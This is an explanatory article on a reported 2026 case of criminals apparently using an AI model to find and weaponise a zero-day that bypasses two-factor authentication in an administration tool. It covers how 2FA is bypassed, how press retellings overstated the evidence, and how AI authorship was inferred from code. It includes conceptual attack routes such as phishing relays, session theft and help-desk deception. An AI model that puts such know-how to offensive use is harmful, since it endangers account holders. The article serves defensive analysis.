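# AI-generated zero-day exploits that bypass two-factor authentication: what has been demonstrated and what has only been asserted

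## Zero-days, exploits and two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a one-time code from a phone or a touch on a security key. Websites adopted it because people reuse passwords, type them into fake pages and have them exposed in company data breaches. With 2FA switched on, a stolen password alone should not be enough to log in. A 2FA bypass is any way of getting into the account without giving the second proof.

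A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, or an exploit for one. No patch exists, so even people who install every update promptly are exposed.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's report *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described criminals who had a zero-day exploit for bypassing 2FA on a popular system administration tool. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The phrase "an AI-generated zero-day that bypasses 2FA" combines at least six claims, and the public evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how exploits and logins work.

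### From flaw to exploit

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to get a result the attacker wants. To develop an exploit, someone has to notice the mistake, find out which inputs or requests reach it, and turn its effect into something useful, such as access to an account or control of a machine. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows the flaw is usable, and it may be enough for a bug report. Criminals who want to attack thousands of sites need a version that works on different set-ups and seldom fails. Security researchers call developing such a version weaponisation.

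A disclosed flaw usually receives a public identifier, called a CVE, and often a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Yet Google's analysts saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The number of flaws found, by AI or by anyone else, is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks.

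Some flaws are also easier to find than others. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it should not, which often causes a crash. Testers can look for such flaws with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. With a logic flaw, such as the one in the May case, the code runs as written without crashing but rests on a wrong rule or assumption. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) classed roughly 35% as memory-safety problems. They found logic and design flaws harder for vendors to detect because the software is behaving as its designers intended.

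### Zero-days and N-days

An N-day is a vulnerability that has been disclosed or patched but remains on systems whose owners have not updated them. Finding one is easier than finding a zero-day because the patch is a clue. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the changed lines tend to point to the mistake, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains. Someone looking for a zero-day has to search the whole program without that clue.

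N-days stay useful for a long time because owners patch flaws far more slowly than attackers exploit them. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a high-severity flaw and its exploitation, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). Moody's found that the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026).

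Another measure, the mean time to exploit, is the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. Most first attacks may still have come after it, because a few flaws exploited months before their patches can pull the mean below zero.

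The line between the two categories depends on how one defines a zero-day. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it in the wild before a patch was available. By that rule, a flaw does not count if defenders catch the exploit before attackers use it, even if the software's maker had never heard of the flaw. The wider definition, a flaw unknown to the maker, includes such cases and matches Google's use of the word in May.

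Some people may know about a flaw before users can install a patch. Google (2023) described Android flaws that the original developer had fixed but phone manufacturers had not yet patched, so a flaw could be known throughout the industry while phone owners had no fix to install. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose own AI agents (language models that use tools to work through many-step tasks on their own) found an exploit before the public patch, starting from little more than a rough idea of the problem. A claim that a flaw was unknown is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies to whom and on what date.

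Sellers have a reason to blur the difference between zero-days and known flaws. Rapid7 monitored 63 underground posts in the third quarter of 2026. In 14 of them, people sold, shared or discussed exploits or purported zero-days, and most of those 14 referred to flaws that vendors or the US government had already listed.

### How a login with a second factor works

The July 2025 revision of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out how logins should work for US federal services, though anyone may follow it. It divides proofs of identity into things you know, such as a password; things you have, such as a phone or key; and things you are, such as a fingerprint. Two-factor authentication requires proofs of two different types, so two passwords would not qualify.

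At login, the server first compares the password the user typed with a scrambled record that it keeps in place of the password itself. A match shows only that somebody has the password.

The next step is the challenge, in which the server checks whether the account needs a second factor and, if it does, asks for one. The code that makes this decision can contain mistakes.

The user then responds, with a code, an approval or a cryptographic signature, and the server checks the response.

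If everything passes, the server opens a session and issues a long random secret. The user's browser usually stores this secret as a cookie and sends it with each later request, so the user does not have to log in again on every page. For ordinary two-factor accounts, Temoshok and colleagues recommend ending the session after 24 hours at most, or after an hour without activity. Until the session ends, most systems treat anyone who presents the secret as the user.

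The response step varies most from service to service, and its details decide which attacks work.

**One-time codes.** An authenticator app and the server share a secret key. Each combines the key with the current time or a counter to produce a short code, often six digits, and the server accepts the app's code if the two match. A clock-based code must change at least every two minutes, and the server may accept each code only once. Six digits allow a million possibilities, so the server must also limit failed guesses. Services can instead generate a random code and send it by text message or voice call. Such a code expires within ten minutes, and requesting a new one must not reset the count of failed guesses, or an attacker could guess indefinitely. NIST restricts delivery over the phone network and prohibits sending second-factor codes by email, partly because a password alone may open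 the mailbox.

With **push approval**, the service sends a prompt to an app on the user's phone. In the simplest design the user just taps "approve", so an attacker who already has the password can send repeated prompts until the user gives in. The 2025 revision no longer accepts designs in which the user compares two numbers and approves, because people approve without comparing. The user must copy a number from one device to the other, for instance by typing the number on the login screen into the phone.

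**Security keys and passkeys.** The user's device holds a private cryptographic key and signs a fresh challenge from the server, so there is no code to read out or copy. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for such logins, the device picks its key according to the site's authenticated domain name, so a fake site with a similar name cannot obtain a signature that the real site would accept. NIST calls this property phishing resistance and requires that it not depend on the user spotting the fake. One-time codes and push approvals lack it. A passkey is a credential of this type that can often be copied among a user's devices through a cloud account. NIST's highest assurance level excludes copyable keys because it requires a key that cannot leave its hardware.

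### Ways round the second factor

An attacker can go wrong-footed at the cryptography and still get in, because every step of the login offers another opening.

A logic flaw in the service may cause the server to skip the second check after a correct password, because a faulty rule in the code treats the login as one that needs no second proof. In the May case, Google Threat Intelligence Group traced the fault to a trust assumption that a developer had hardcoded. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, so the flaw removed only the second factor.

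Account recovery or code delivery may be weak. Services have to let people back in when they lose their phones. Temoshok and colleagues call recovery the weak point of many authentication mechanisms, since cheap backup methods are often less secure than the login they replace. For a two-factor account, their guidelines require, for example, two recovery codes that reach the user by different methods, or one code plus an authenticator already tied to the account. A service that lets a user reset everything with one emailed link has a design flaw, even if its code works as planned.

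A phishing site may relay a victim's password and genuine one-time code to the real site before the code expires. The real server works correctly when it accepts the code, which is valid but not tied to the connection it came through.

An attacker may steal the session after login, commonly by taking the browser cookie from an infected computer. The user has already passed the second-factor check by then, so the attacker does not need to. A flaw in the website can sometimes expose a cookie too, but that flaw is in session handling rather than in the second-factor check.

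Finally, an attacker may deceive a person, such as a user who approves a prompt or a help-desk worker who resets somebody's second factor over the phone. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year of breach investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes groups that target help desks for this purpose. Voice phishing of all kinds began 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025.

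Only a skipped check and a weak recovery or delivery process are software or design flaws in the service. The others need no flaw there at all, and a stronger second factor helps against some routes but not others:

| Route | Step it attacks | Flaw in the service? | Would a security key stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server wrongly skips the check | Challenge | Yes, in the code | No, the server never asks for the key |
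| Weak recovery or code delivery | Around the challenge | Yes, in the design | Not if recovery works without the key |
| Live relay by a phishing site | Response | No | Yes |
| Stolen session | Session | Usually not | No, the login is already over |
| Deceived user or help desk | Response or recovery | No | Often for the user, not for a help desk that can replace the key |

The table also shows why "bypasses 2FA" is a loose description, since it applies to both relay sites and zero-days. A relay site works against many services but needs a victim to fall for it each time. A zero-day in the 2FA check needs only a leaked password, but it works against one product and only until the vendor patches it.

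### Six claims in one phrase

"An AI-generated zero-day that bypasses 2FA" breaks down as follows.

1. The flaw was unknown. The maker had no report of it and had issued no patch when the attackers obtained the exploit.
2. The exploit works. Somebody ran it against an unpatched copy of the software and got in. Working in a test and working in the attackers' hands can differ: SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with its use.
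3. AI found the flaw. A model pointed out the mistake, or did enough of the search that the attackers would otherwise have missed it.
4. AI wrote the exploit. A model produced the code, whoever had found the flaw.
5. The exploit defeats 2FA, under stated conditions. The conditions include whether the attacker needs the password first, which product and versions are affected, and whether the flaw exists in the default set-up.
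6. Criminals used it on victims. Planning a campaign is not enough. Google's own wording was that its discovery "may have prevented its use".

One of these claims can be true when another is false. If a skilled researcher finds a flaw by hand and asks a chatbot for a tidy script, the fourth claim is true and the third is false. If a model finds the flaw and a person writes the attack, the third is true and the fourth is false. The fifth can also be entirely true when the sixth is false. Evidence for one claim therefore may not support another. For example, the style of a script may be good evidence of who wrote it but almost no evidence of who found the flaw.

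### Four grades of evidence

Each claim can carry one of four grades.

A claim is asserted when someone states it without support that others can check. For example, after official patches for two PHP flaws appeared on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work circulated online, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). The claim that these exploits worked was only an assertion until somebody ran them.

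A claim is inferred when someone concludes it from indirect traces. Google's judgement that an AI model helped in the May case is inferred, because Google based it on the structure and content of the code.

A claim is demonstrated when a result that others can check shows it to be true. An AI agent from the company Hacktron is credited with finding a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, CVE-2026-1731. Google saw six groups of attackers exploit the flaw within a week of its disclosure, so it was real and usable. Those attacks don't show who or what found the flaw, and CVE records have no standard tag for discovery by AI.

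A claim is reproduced when someone with no stake in it repeats the result. For example, the claim that a published exploit works reaches this grade when an independent tester runs the exploit on an unpatched copy of the software in a laboratory and gets in.

The grades measure what outsiders can verify, so a claim with a low grade may still be true. An investigator may hold server logs, seized files or correspondence with the vendor that would raise a claim from inferred to demonstrated if published. Security companies often withhold such material, sometimes for good reason, since other attackers could use a published working exploit.

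## What Google reported in May 2026 and how it was retold

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published the case on 11 May 2026 in a long report on how attackers use AI. It takes up three paragraphs, two figures, a bullet point in the summary and a row in an appendix. Journalists have relied almost entirely on those passages and on interviews with John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst.

### The report of 11 May

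According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, several "prominent cyber crime threat actors" planned a mass exploitation operation together, an attack on many copies of the same software at once. Google's analysts studied exploits connected with the plan, including a Python script that let its user bypass 2FA on a "popular open-source, web-based system administration tool". Administrators use such tools to run servers from a browser, so an attacker who gets into an administrator's account may be able to control the server.

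Google reported the flaw privately to the vendor, giving it a chance to write a patch before the flaw became public. Google also notified law enforcement, according to O'Brien's *‘It’s here’* (2026) for the Associated Press. Google did not mention a patch in its own report, but CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that one exists.

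In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, Hultquist explained why criminals would want to attack so many targets at once. Extortionists have to reveal themselves to their victims to demand money, so they cannot quietly use a zero-day for months. Their best option is to use it on as many targets as possible before anyone can patch. Early discovery therefore removes most of the exploit's value to them.

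Google described the outcome in two sentences that do not fit together well. It first wrote that it had identified a criminal "using a zero-day exploit that we believe was developed with AI". It then wrote that the criminal "planned to use it" and that Google's "proactive counter discovery may have prevented its use". Google most likely meant that the criminals had the exploit and intended to use it widely, and that it could not be sure what would have happened otherwise. The word "may" leaves open the possibility that the campaign would have failed anyway, or that the exploit saw some use before Google stepped in. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, a short Google announcement, kept the same hedge.

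Google had "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to "support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. It later removed the word "likely" from this sentence. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* and Landymore's *Google Alarmed by Formidable AI-Powered Zero-Day Cyberattack* both quoted Google as writing that the criminals "likely leveraged" a model, and a copy of the report on a Chinese aggregator site, Google Cloud Blog's *GTIG AI 威胁追踪器*, has the same words. By 6 June, Google's own page read only "leveraged".

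Intelligence analysts normally use "likely" to express how probable something is and "high confidence" to express how good their evidence is, so the sentence makes a stronger claim without "likely". An editor may only have wanted to tidy up a double hedge, and the evidence Google lists after the sentence is the same in both versions.

Other parts of the report describe AI's role more firmly still. Google headed the passage "Cyber Crime Threat Actors Discover and Weaponize Zero-Day Using AI", and wrote in a figure caption that the criminals used AI "to identify and exploit" the flaw. But CyberScoop, which interviewed Hultquist, reported that Google's analysts had yet to determine whether AI had found the flaw. They were "fairly confident" only that the criminals had used AI in a meaningful way throughout the process. Google thus gave the public at least two accounts of AI's part in the discovery,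 and a reader who saw only the heading would get the stronger one.

### A hardcoded exception to the 2FA rule

Google described the flaw only by type. A developer had hardcoded a trust assumption, meaning the program contained a built-in rule that treated certain logins as safe. Google also referred to "hardcoded exceptions" that contradicted the tool's 2FA enforcement.

An invented example shows how such a contradiction can arise. Suppose the main rule of a control panel for web servers is that anyone who has switched on 2FA must enter a code at every login. To save colleagues from fetching their phones, a developer adds an exception that skips the code for logins from the office's own network. The exception assumes that everyone on that network is a trusted colleague, which may be true in the developer's office. But a customer may set up the panel so that every visitor appears to come from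 the office network, and the panel then never asks for a code. A thief still needs a password, but one who has stolen an administrator's password can log in even though the administrator switched on 2FA.

Someone who tested this imaginary panel only from outside the office network would see correct codes work and wrong codes fail, and would find no fault. To notice the mistake, they would have to read the two rules together and check whether the second can cancel the first. Automated tools seldom check for this. Fuzzers look for crashes, and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, mostly look for places where untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation. Google has not published the real exception, so it may look quite different from this invented one.

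The need for a valid username and password also limited what the real criminals could have done. To attack thousands of installations, they would have needed working passwords for all of them, and Google has not disclosed whether they had them. The exploit would have helped them only against accounts protected by 2FA, since a stolen password would have been enough to get into the others.

Stolen passwords are common enough to make such an exploit valuable to criminals, but the flaw was less serious than the worst ones in server software, which let attackers in without any credentials.

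### What Google withheld

Google withheld almost every detail that an outsider would need to check the account.

| Detail | What is public | From |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Popular, open source, web-based, for system administration | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| The CVE and the affected versions | Nothing | |
| The criminals | "Strong record" of mass exploitation; no evidence of a tie to a hostile government | CyberScoop; O'Brien |
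| The AI model | Not Gemini, and most likely not Claude Mythos | Google Threat Intelligence Group; O'Brien |
| The script | A description of its style and function, without the full code | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| How Google found the exploit | Nothing | |
| When Google found it and when the vendor patched it | Nothing beyond the date of the report | |

Gemini is Google's own model, so the company could check its own records for signs of misuse. Anthropic had announced its Claude Mythos model a month earlier and shared it with only a small group of organisations because of its hacking ability. Google has not explained how it excluded Mythos.

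CipherWatch (2026), a security news site, noted on the day of the report that nobody had disclosed a CVE. No later news report, vendor advisory or CVE entry is known to have identified the tool. A matching CVE may well exist, but vendors of administration software sometimes fix login flaws without explaining who reported them or why, and Google's description is too general to pick out one fix.

There were good reasons to keep the tool's name secret in May. The tool is open source, so attackers who knew its name could have found the patch, and from it the flaw, while many administrators had still not updated. But the secrecy also meant that those administrators could not tell whether they needed to hurry. The case for secrecy has since weakened. By early December almost seven months had passed, more than twice the median patching time that Moody's found. Some copies are surely still unpatched,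 but the benefit of letting outsiders check the claim has grown relative to the risk.

*Двухфакторная защита больше не гарантия безопасности*, an article on the Russian technology news site CNews, instead attributes the silence to an agreement between Google and the vendor. That may be true, since vendors often ask for time, but Google gave no reason in its report.

### How the story changed in the retelling

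Within days, news sites, security blogs and automated summaries had repeated the story, and many of them changed it while shortening it.

Some of the confusion began with Google, which wrote that its analysts had found "a zero-day vulnerability implemented in a Python script". The script is the exploit, and the vulnerability is in the administration tool. The same confusion appears in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, which reported that the criminals worked together to find "a bug in a Python script", and in CyberScoop, which wrote that the defect "impacted a Python script". Landymore, writing for Futurism, placed the flaw in Google's own software, an error that Google's wording does not explain, since Google had disclosed the flaw to another vendor. The Independent's *Hackers use AI to create worst security flaw for first time* (2026) attributed the flaw itself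 to AI, but in Google's account a developer made the mistake and the criminals found it.

Google qualified its finding with "we believe", but several outlets retold it with more certainty. SiliconANGLE called it "the first confirmed case of its kind". Everykey, a security vendor, wrote in its newsletter *Google Caught the First AI-Generated Zero-Day. Now What?* that Google had "confirmed the first AI-generated zero-day in the wild". CyberScoop's article was careful, but CyberScoop wrote in its summary that artifacts in the code "proved AI was heavily involved". Machine Herald (2026), whose article carries the byline of an AI model, described Google's finding as documented "in unambiguous terms", then quoted the passage with both "we believe" and "may have prevented" intact.

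None of these outlets had a second source for the case, so their articles all repeat the same account. The Hacker News quoted an outside expert, Ryan Dewhurst of the security company watchTowr, but he spoke generally about AI speeding up attacks and did not comment on the script.

Google claimed that a model supported the criminals' work, but some retellings credited AI with the whole exploit. Larsen (2026), a member of the Google team that published the research, kept to the original claim in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, where he described the exploit as "developed with the assistance of AI". SecurityWeek used "believed to have been developed" in its article but "AI-Generated" in its headline. CNews described an exploit created entirely by artificial intelligence. Everykey described one "engineered autonomously" and added "No human in the loop" in the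 caption to its illustration. Google did not report that the exploit was made without people. Its account describes people's involvement throughout, including forming a partnership and choosing a target.

Two outlets also presented a general remark about AI as a description of the event. Google had written that leading models are increasingly able to infer what a developer intended and spot where the code contradicts it, though they still struggle with complicated permission systems in large companies. In *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days*, ITPro deduced from this that the model in this case had read the developer's intent. Axios wrote, more cautiously, that the model "appeared to identify" the hidden assumption. Google had published no record of what the criminals asked a model or what it answered.

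Several outlets described a planned attack as one that had taken place. *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow* (Curry, 2026) described a hacking group "deploying" the exploit. Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline about hackers using AI "to break into computers", although O'Brien wrote in the story that Google had disrupted the operation before it did any damage. CNews reported a real attack. CipherWatch went furthest, describing an exploit "deployed in a live exploitation campaign" and saying that exploitation had occurred before the patch was available. Google never reported that, and CipherWatch's account of the campaign cited no other evidence for it. Google's own phrase "a threat actor using a zero-day exploit" may have encouraged all four. The Hacker News wrote that criminals had put AI "to use in the wild". That sentence concerns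 the use of AI to find flaws and write code, but it is easy to misread as a statement about the exploit.

Other outlets exaggerated in the opposite direction, overstating the certainty that Google had prevented the attack. TechNadu's *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* changed Google's "may have prevented" to "likely prevented". The Next Web stated as fact that Google found the flaw before anyone deployed it. The wire story *Google Says Hackers Are Pushing Innovation in AI-Enabled Hacking Operations* (Vicens and Tabahriti, 2026) reported that the planned attack "was blocked before it could be used". ITPro announced in its headline that "we just narrowly avoided" a mass exploitation event, then quoted "may have prevented" further down. An AI-generated summary from the OECD's incident monitor, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack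 Attempt* (2026), described the attack as "detected and stopped".

The press may not be solely to blame for this certainty, because O'Brien attributed to Google the statement that it disrupted the operation in time. But one cautious sentence had now led to both a story that the criminals attacked and a story that Google certainly stopped them.

**From one product to 2FA in general.** The CNews headline translates as "Two-factor protection is no longer a guarantee of security". The flaw was in one administration tool, and Google reported no weakness in one-time codes, security keys or any other product's login. Two-factor authentication was never a guarantee, since attackers could already get around it with relay sites and stolen sessions. CNews also left out that the exploit requires a valid password. Landymore mentioned this requirement but then suggested that the bypass could have been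 catastrophic even if attackers had no password. As he implies, they might have guessed weak passwords, but they would still have needed a valid one to use the flaw.

Automated summaries added other errors. The OECD's summary refers to several "zero-day exploits" aimed at "two-factor authentication systems", and the summary attached to the Chinese copy of Google Cloud Blog's text suggests that Chinese and North Korean groups may have developed the exploit. In Google's report, the sentence about those countries directly follows the one about the criminals but concerns other activity. According to O'Brien, Google had no evidence of a link to a hostile government.

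Some coverage was both brief and accurate. Help Net Security used "likely built with AI" in its headline, and Axios opened its report with the phrase "may be the first known case". Both also listed the features of the code that had led Google to its conclusion, so readers could judge the inference.

### "Probably many more"

Hultquist told several outlets that the case was the "tip of the iceberg". Axios and SiliconANGLE both carried his statement that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". Journalists often gave this remark as much space as the case itself.

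His reasons are sensible. Google had shown in late 2024 that AI could find unknown flaws, when its AI agent, Big Sleep, discovered one. Hultquist told CyberScoop that this had been the real watershed, so by May 2026 criminals had had well over a year to try the same thing with improving models. They also had a motive, because AI helps them move faster. O'Brien quoted him on their race to steal data or launch ransomware before defenders stop them. Finally, investigators see only part of what happens. He told the New York Times, as Landymore reported, that this was "just the first tangible evidence that we can see". Google recognised AI's involvement from traces in the code, which a more careful criminal could have removed.

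The first two reasons show that other criminals could have done this and had a motive, but not that they did. The third is a good reason not to be reassured by the lack of other known cases. It also makes the remark almost impossible to test, because if investigators find no more cases, the criminals may have hidden their traces. Hultquist gave no number or period, and he did not specify whether "AI-developed" includes a flaw that a person found and a chatbot helped to exploit.

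He is well placed to make a guess, because his group draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and on what Google observes of attackers using Gemini. But Google also sells security services, and in the same report it presented its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws as part of the solution. His remark is an expert judgement that outsiders cannot check, so it counts as asserted.

Hultquist wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted in Insurance Business' *Google warns*, that the details of the event mattered less than the evidence that attackers had begun using AI in this way. That is reasonable advice for a company deciding how fast to patch, but it is less helpful for establishing what happened in May, which depends on those details.

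### Grading the case

Three of the six claims are about the flaw and the exploit, not AI, and have only been asserted: that the flaw was unknown, that the exploit works, and that it defeats 2FA.

Google's statement that the flaw was unknown is probably true. Google informed the vendor and law enforcement, either of which could have contradicted it, and the vendor's patch suggests that the vendor accepted the flaw as real. But the public learned of the patch through reports based on Google's account, and no vendor is known to have publicly confirmed any of this. Google has also not given the date when the criminals obtained the exploit, which would settle whether the vendor was still unaware of the flaw.

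Google says the exploit bypasses 2FA only if the attacker already has a valid username and password, and its explanation of the fault is specific and plausible. It has not disclosed which versions were vulnerable or whether the default set-up had the fault, so outsiders cannot estimate how many installations were at risk.

The claim that the exploit works is the weakest of the three. Google wrote that the script lets its user bypass 2FA but described no test. SiliconANGLE called the exploit "working" even though it also reported errors in the criminals' implementation. Google's published report does not mention such errors, and SiliconANGLE did not explain whether they were in the script or in the criminals' wider operation. A flawed script might still succeed on some machines. A patch is evidence that the flaw was real, but not that this script could exploit it.

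Google said the criminals planned to use the exploit, but it did not say they had used it on victims, and it did not publish how it learned of the plan. No victim is publicly known, and the articles that describe an attack offer no evidence beyond Google's report. SiliconANGLE's remark about errors raises the possibility that somebody tried the exploit and failed, since errors can only interfere with use if someone attempts it or is about to. Google has not published any such attempt.

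The remaining two claims, that AI found the flaw and that AI wrote the exploit, depend on what can be inferred about the author from the code.

For the others, the most useful missing fact is the name of the tool. With it, researchers could compare the versions before and after the patch, find the exception that the developer wrote and check whether it let a login skip the second factor. If it did, the claim about 2FA would move from asserted to demonstrated. They could also ask the vendor when it first heard of the flaw. To show that the criminals' script works, they would need the script as well.

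## How AI authorship was inferred from the code

Google's published evidence that the criminals used AI comes from the style and content of the exploit script. Hultquist told the New York Times that Google had other indicators but declined to discuss them, according to Recently Heard's copy of the newspaper's report, *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. To Find A Major Software Flaw*.

### The traces in the script

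Google Threat Intelligence Group listed many "educational docstrings", an invented CVSS score, detailed help menus and a textbook layout.

A docstring is a note at the top of a Python function that explains what the function does. It doesn't change how the function works, so a criminal writing a script for private use has little reason to include many. Language models add them readily, probably because they learned from well-documented code and because many users want explanations. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), a study of hard-to-read code, supports Google on this point. Redundant comments were the second most common problem in the AI-written samples but were rare in the human-written ones, which mostly suffered from missing comments and inconsistent style.

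People also comment heavily when they write code for others to read. Research code often contains long explanatory comments, as Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) note in *AICD Bench*. Someone who sells exploits, or shows others how to use them, has the same reason to explain the code.

The CVSS score is the script's oddest feature, because nobody had disclosed the flaw and there was no official score to copy. Language models often invent plausible details (hallucinations), and a model imitating published exploits, which often start with a header giving the flaw's severity, might make up a number. But a person can also score an undisclosed flaw, because the formula is public, and a seller could use a high score as advertising. Google has not published the score or explained how it decided that a model had invented it. A score that contradicted the facts, such as one that rated the flaw as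 usable without a password, would look more like a model's guess than a careful calculation.

A help menu is the text a command-line program prints when someone asks how to run it. A group sharing a tool needs one more than a lone attacker does, and according to Google, several criminals were working together. Python's standard library also generates much of the menu automatically.

One example Google gave of the textbook layout was a tidy block of code that stores the colours for on-screen text. People were writing hacking tools with coloured output long before language models existed. Google called the layout "highly characteristic" of the models' training data, but that data consists largely of code that people wrote. A model may still follow textbook style more consistently than most people do.

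A person careful enough to document every function will probably also write a help menu and keep the layout tidy, so finding all three features is not much stronger evidence of AI authorship than finding one. The invented score adds the most evidence, because a programmer's carefulness does not explain it.

A model may also have played a smaller part than the traces suggest. A criminal could write a working exploit by hand, then ask a chatbot to clean it up and document it. The finished script could still have all the features on Google's list, including the invented score.

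Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, reviewed Google's findings before publication and found them persuasive. Quartz (2026) reported that he called them "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene", but he also told the New York Times that "A.I.-authored code does not announce itself." Neither article mentions whether he saw the whole script or the indicators that Google kept back.

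His comparison is too generous in one respect. A fingerprint can identify one person, but these traces point only to language models in general.

### Who wrote the script and who found the flaw

How much a trace proves depends on how much more often it appears in AI-written scripts than in human-written ones, and on how likely AI authorship seemed beforehand. Nobody has measured either for criminal exploits, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

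Suppose that 40% of AI-written exploit scripts have traces like these and 2% of human-written ones do. The traces are then 20 times as likely in an AI-written script as in a human-written one. An analyst who initially put the chance of AI authorship at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should multiply those odds by 20 to get 20 to 1, or about 95%. An analyst who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should end at 20 to 9, or about 69%.

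The same script can justify high confidence in AI authorship for one analyst and only moderate suspicion for another, depending on how likely each thought AI authorship was before examining the code. By May 2026, so many programmers were using AI that 50% was a reasonable starting estimate for a new Python script, and perhaps too low. A few years earlier, 10% would have been closer.

Signs that AI wrote the script are little evidence that AI also found the flaw. A model asked to write an exploit will add much the same comments and menus whether it found the flaw itself or learned of it from a person. If an analyst is already sure that AI wrote the script and puts the chance that it found the flaw at 30%, that estimate should stay at 30% as long as the comments and menus are equally likely either way.

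A script's style can still indirectly affect the estimated chance that AI found the flaw when the analyst is unsure who wrote the script. Suppose AI finds the flaw in 30% of cases where AI writes the script and 5% of cases where a person writes it. At a 50% chance of AI authorship, the chance that AI found the flaw is 17.5%. If the style raises the chance of AI authorship to 95%, the chance that AI found the flaw rises to about 29%. Even if the style made AI authorship certain, that chance would be only 30%.

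Google's main public argument that AI found the flaw is based on the type of flaw, which Google believes leading models spot better than fuzzers do. This makes discovery by AI plausible, but it doesn't rule out discovery by a person. The administration tool is open source, and human auditors found logic flaws by reading code before language models existed.

The argument therefore provides some evidence that AI found the flaw, but perhaps not much. If this kind of flaw is twice as common among flaws found by AI as among flaws found by people, an initial 30% estimate that AI found this one rises to 46%. Google has published nothing from which to calculate the true ratio.

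Google may have had more evidence. WTOP News' *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026) reported that Google had found evidence that the criminals used a language model to discover the flaw, which conflicts with CyberScoop's account that Google had yet to settle the question. WTOP News did not describe that evidence, which may be among the indicators that Hultquist would not discuss.

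Ryan Hurst, who built login and intrusion-detection software in the 1990s, accepts that a model found the flaw. In Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, he calls it "a real find" and credits the model with work that used to need a competent human auditor. He thinks the operation failed at weaponisation, because the criminals trusted a professional-looking script and left in its tutorial comments and invented score.

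Hurst is probably right that the flaw was real, but he credits the model with finding it only on the basis of Google's argument about the type of flaw, so he adds no new evidence of who found it. His view of the weaponisation is easier to accept. Leaving an invented score in a criminal tool is careless, and the reported errors in the criminals' implementation also suggest carelessness. But he goes too far when he suggests that this carelessness exposed them. Google has not disclosed how it found the exploit, and its analysts may have noticed the style only after they had the script.

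### How well software detects AI-written code

Researchers have built programs to tell AI-written code from human-written code and tested them on far more samples than any analyst could read. These detectors tend to do very well on code that resembles their training examples and much worse on other code.

In 2026, dozens of teams tested detectors of AI-written code on the same data in a competition called SemEval-2026 Task 13. The training set held 500,000 labelled snippets in Python, C++ and Java, nearly all of them Python. The test added languages and kinds of program that were not in the training set. Detectors were scored by macro F1, which averages performance on human and AI code and runs from 0 to 1. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a detector that scored 0.993 on the kinds of code it was trained on and 0.845 on the test. It recognised 94% of the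 AI-written test code but also flagged 24% of the human-written code as AI.

Other teams did worse. In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026), the score fell from 0.99 to 0.35, and people had written 78% of the snippets the detector flagged as AI. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, scored 0.737 and still came sixth out of 81 teams.

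Google treated tutorial-style comments as a sign of AI. Chauhan and Nur also reported two errors in which their detector made the opposite association. It classified a function written by GPT-4 as human because the function's many explanatory comments resembled a human tutorial, and it classified a terse, uncommented human function as AI.

A change in the code's purpose may hurt AI-code detectors more than a change of programming language. Orel and colleagues tested this on two million samples, with AI code from 77 models. Detectors trained on solutions to programming puzzles averaged 0.63 on new puzzles in familiar languages and 0.42 on puzzles in unfamiliar languages. On research code and ordinary software, they averaged about 0.20 even in familiar languages. Random guessing would have scored about 0.46 on the whole test. The samples that fooled every detector were all human-written code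 labelled as AI. The researchers inspected these samples and saw nothing machine-like in them, but the code was unlike the training examples.

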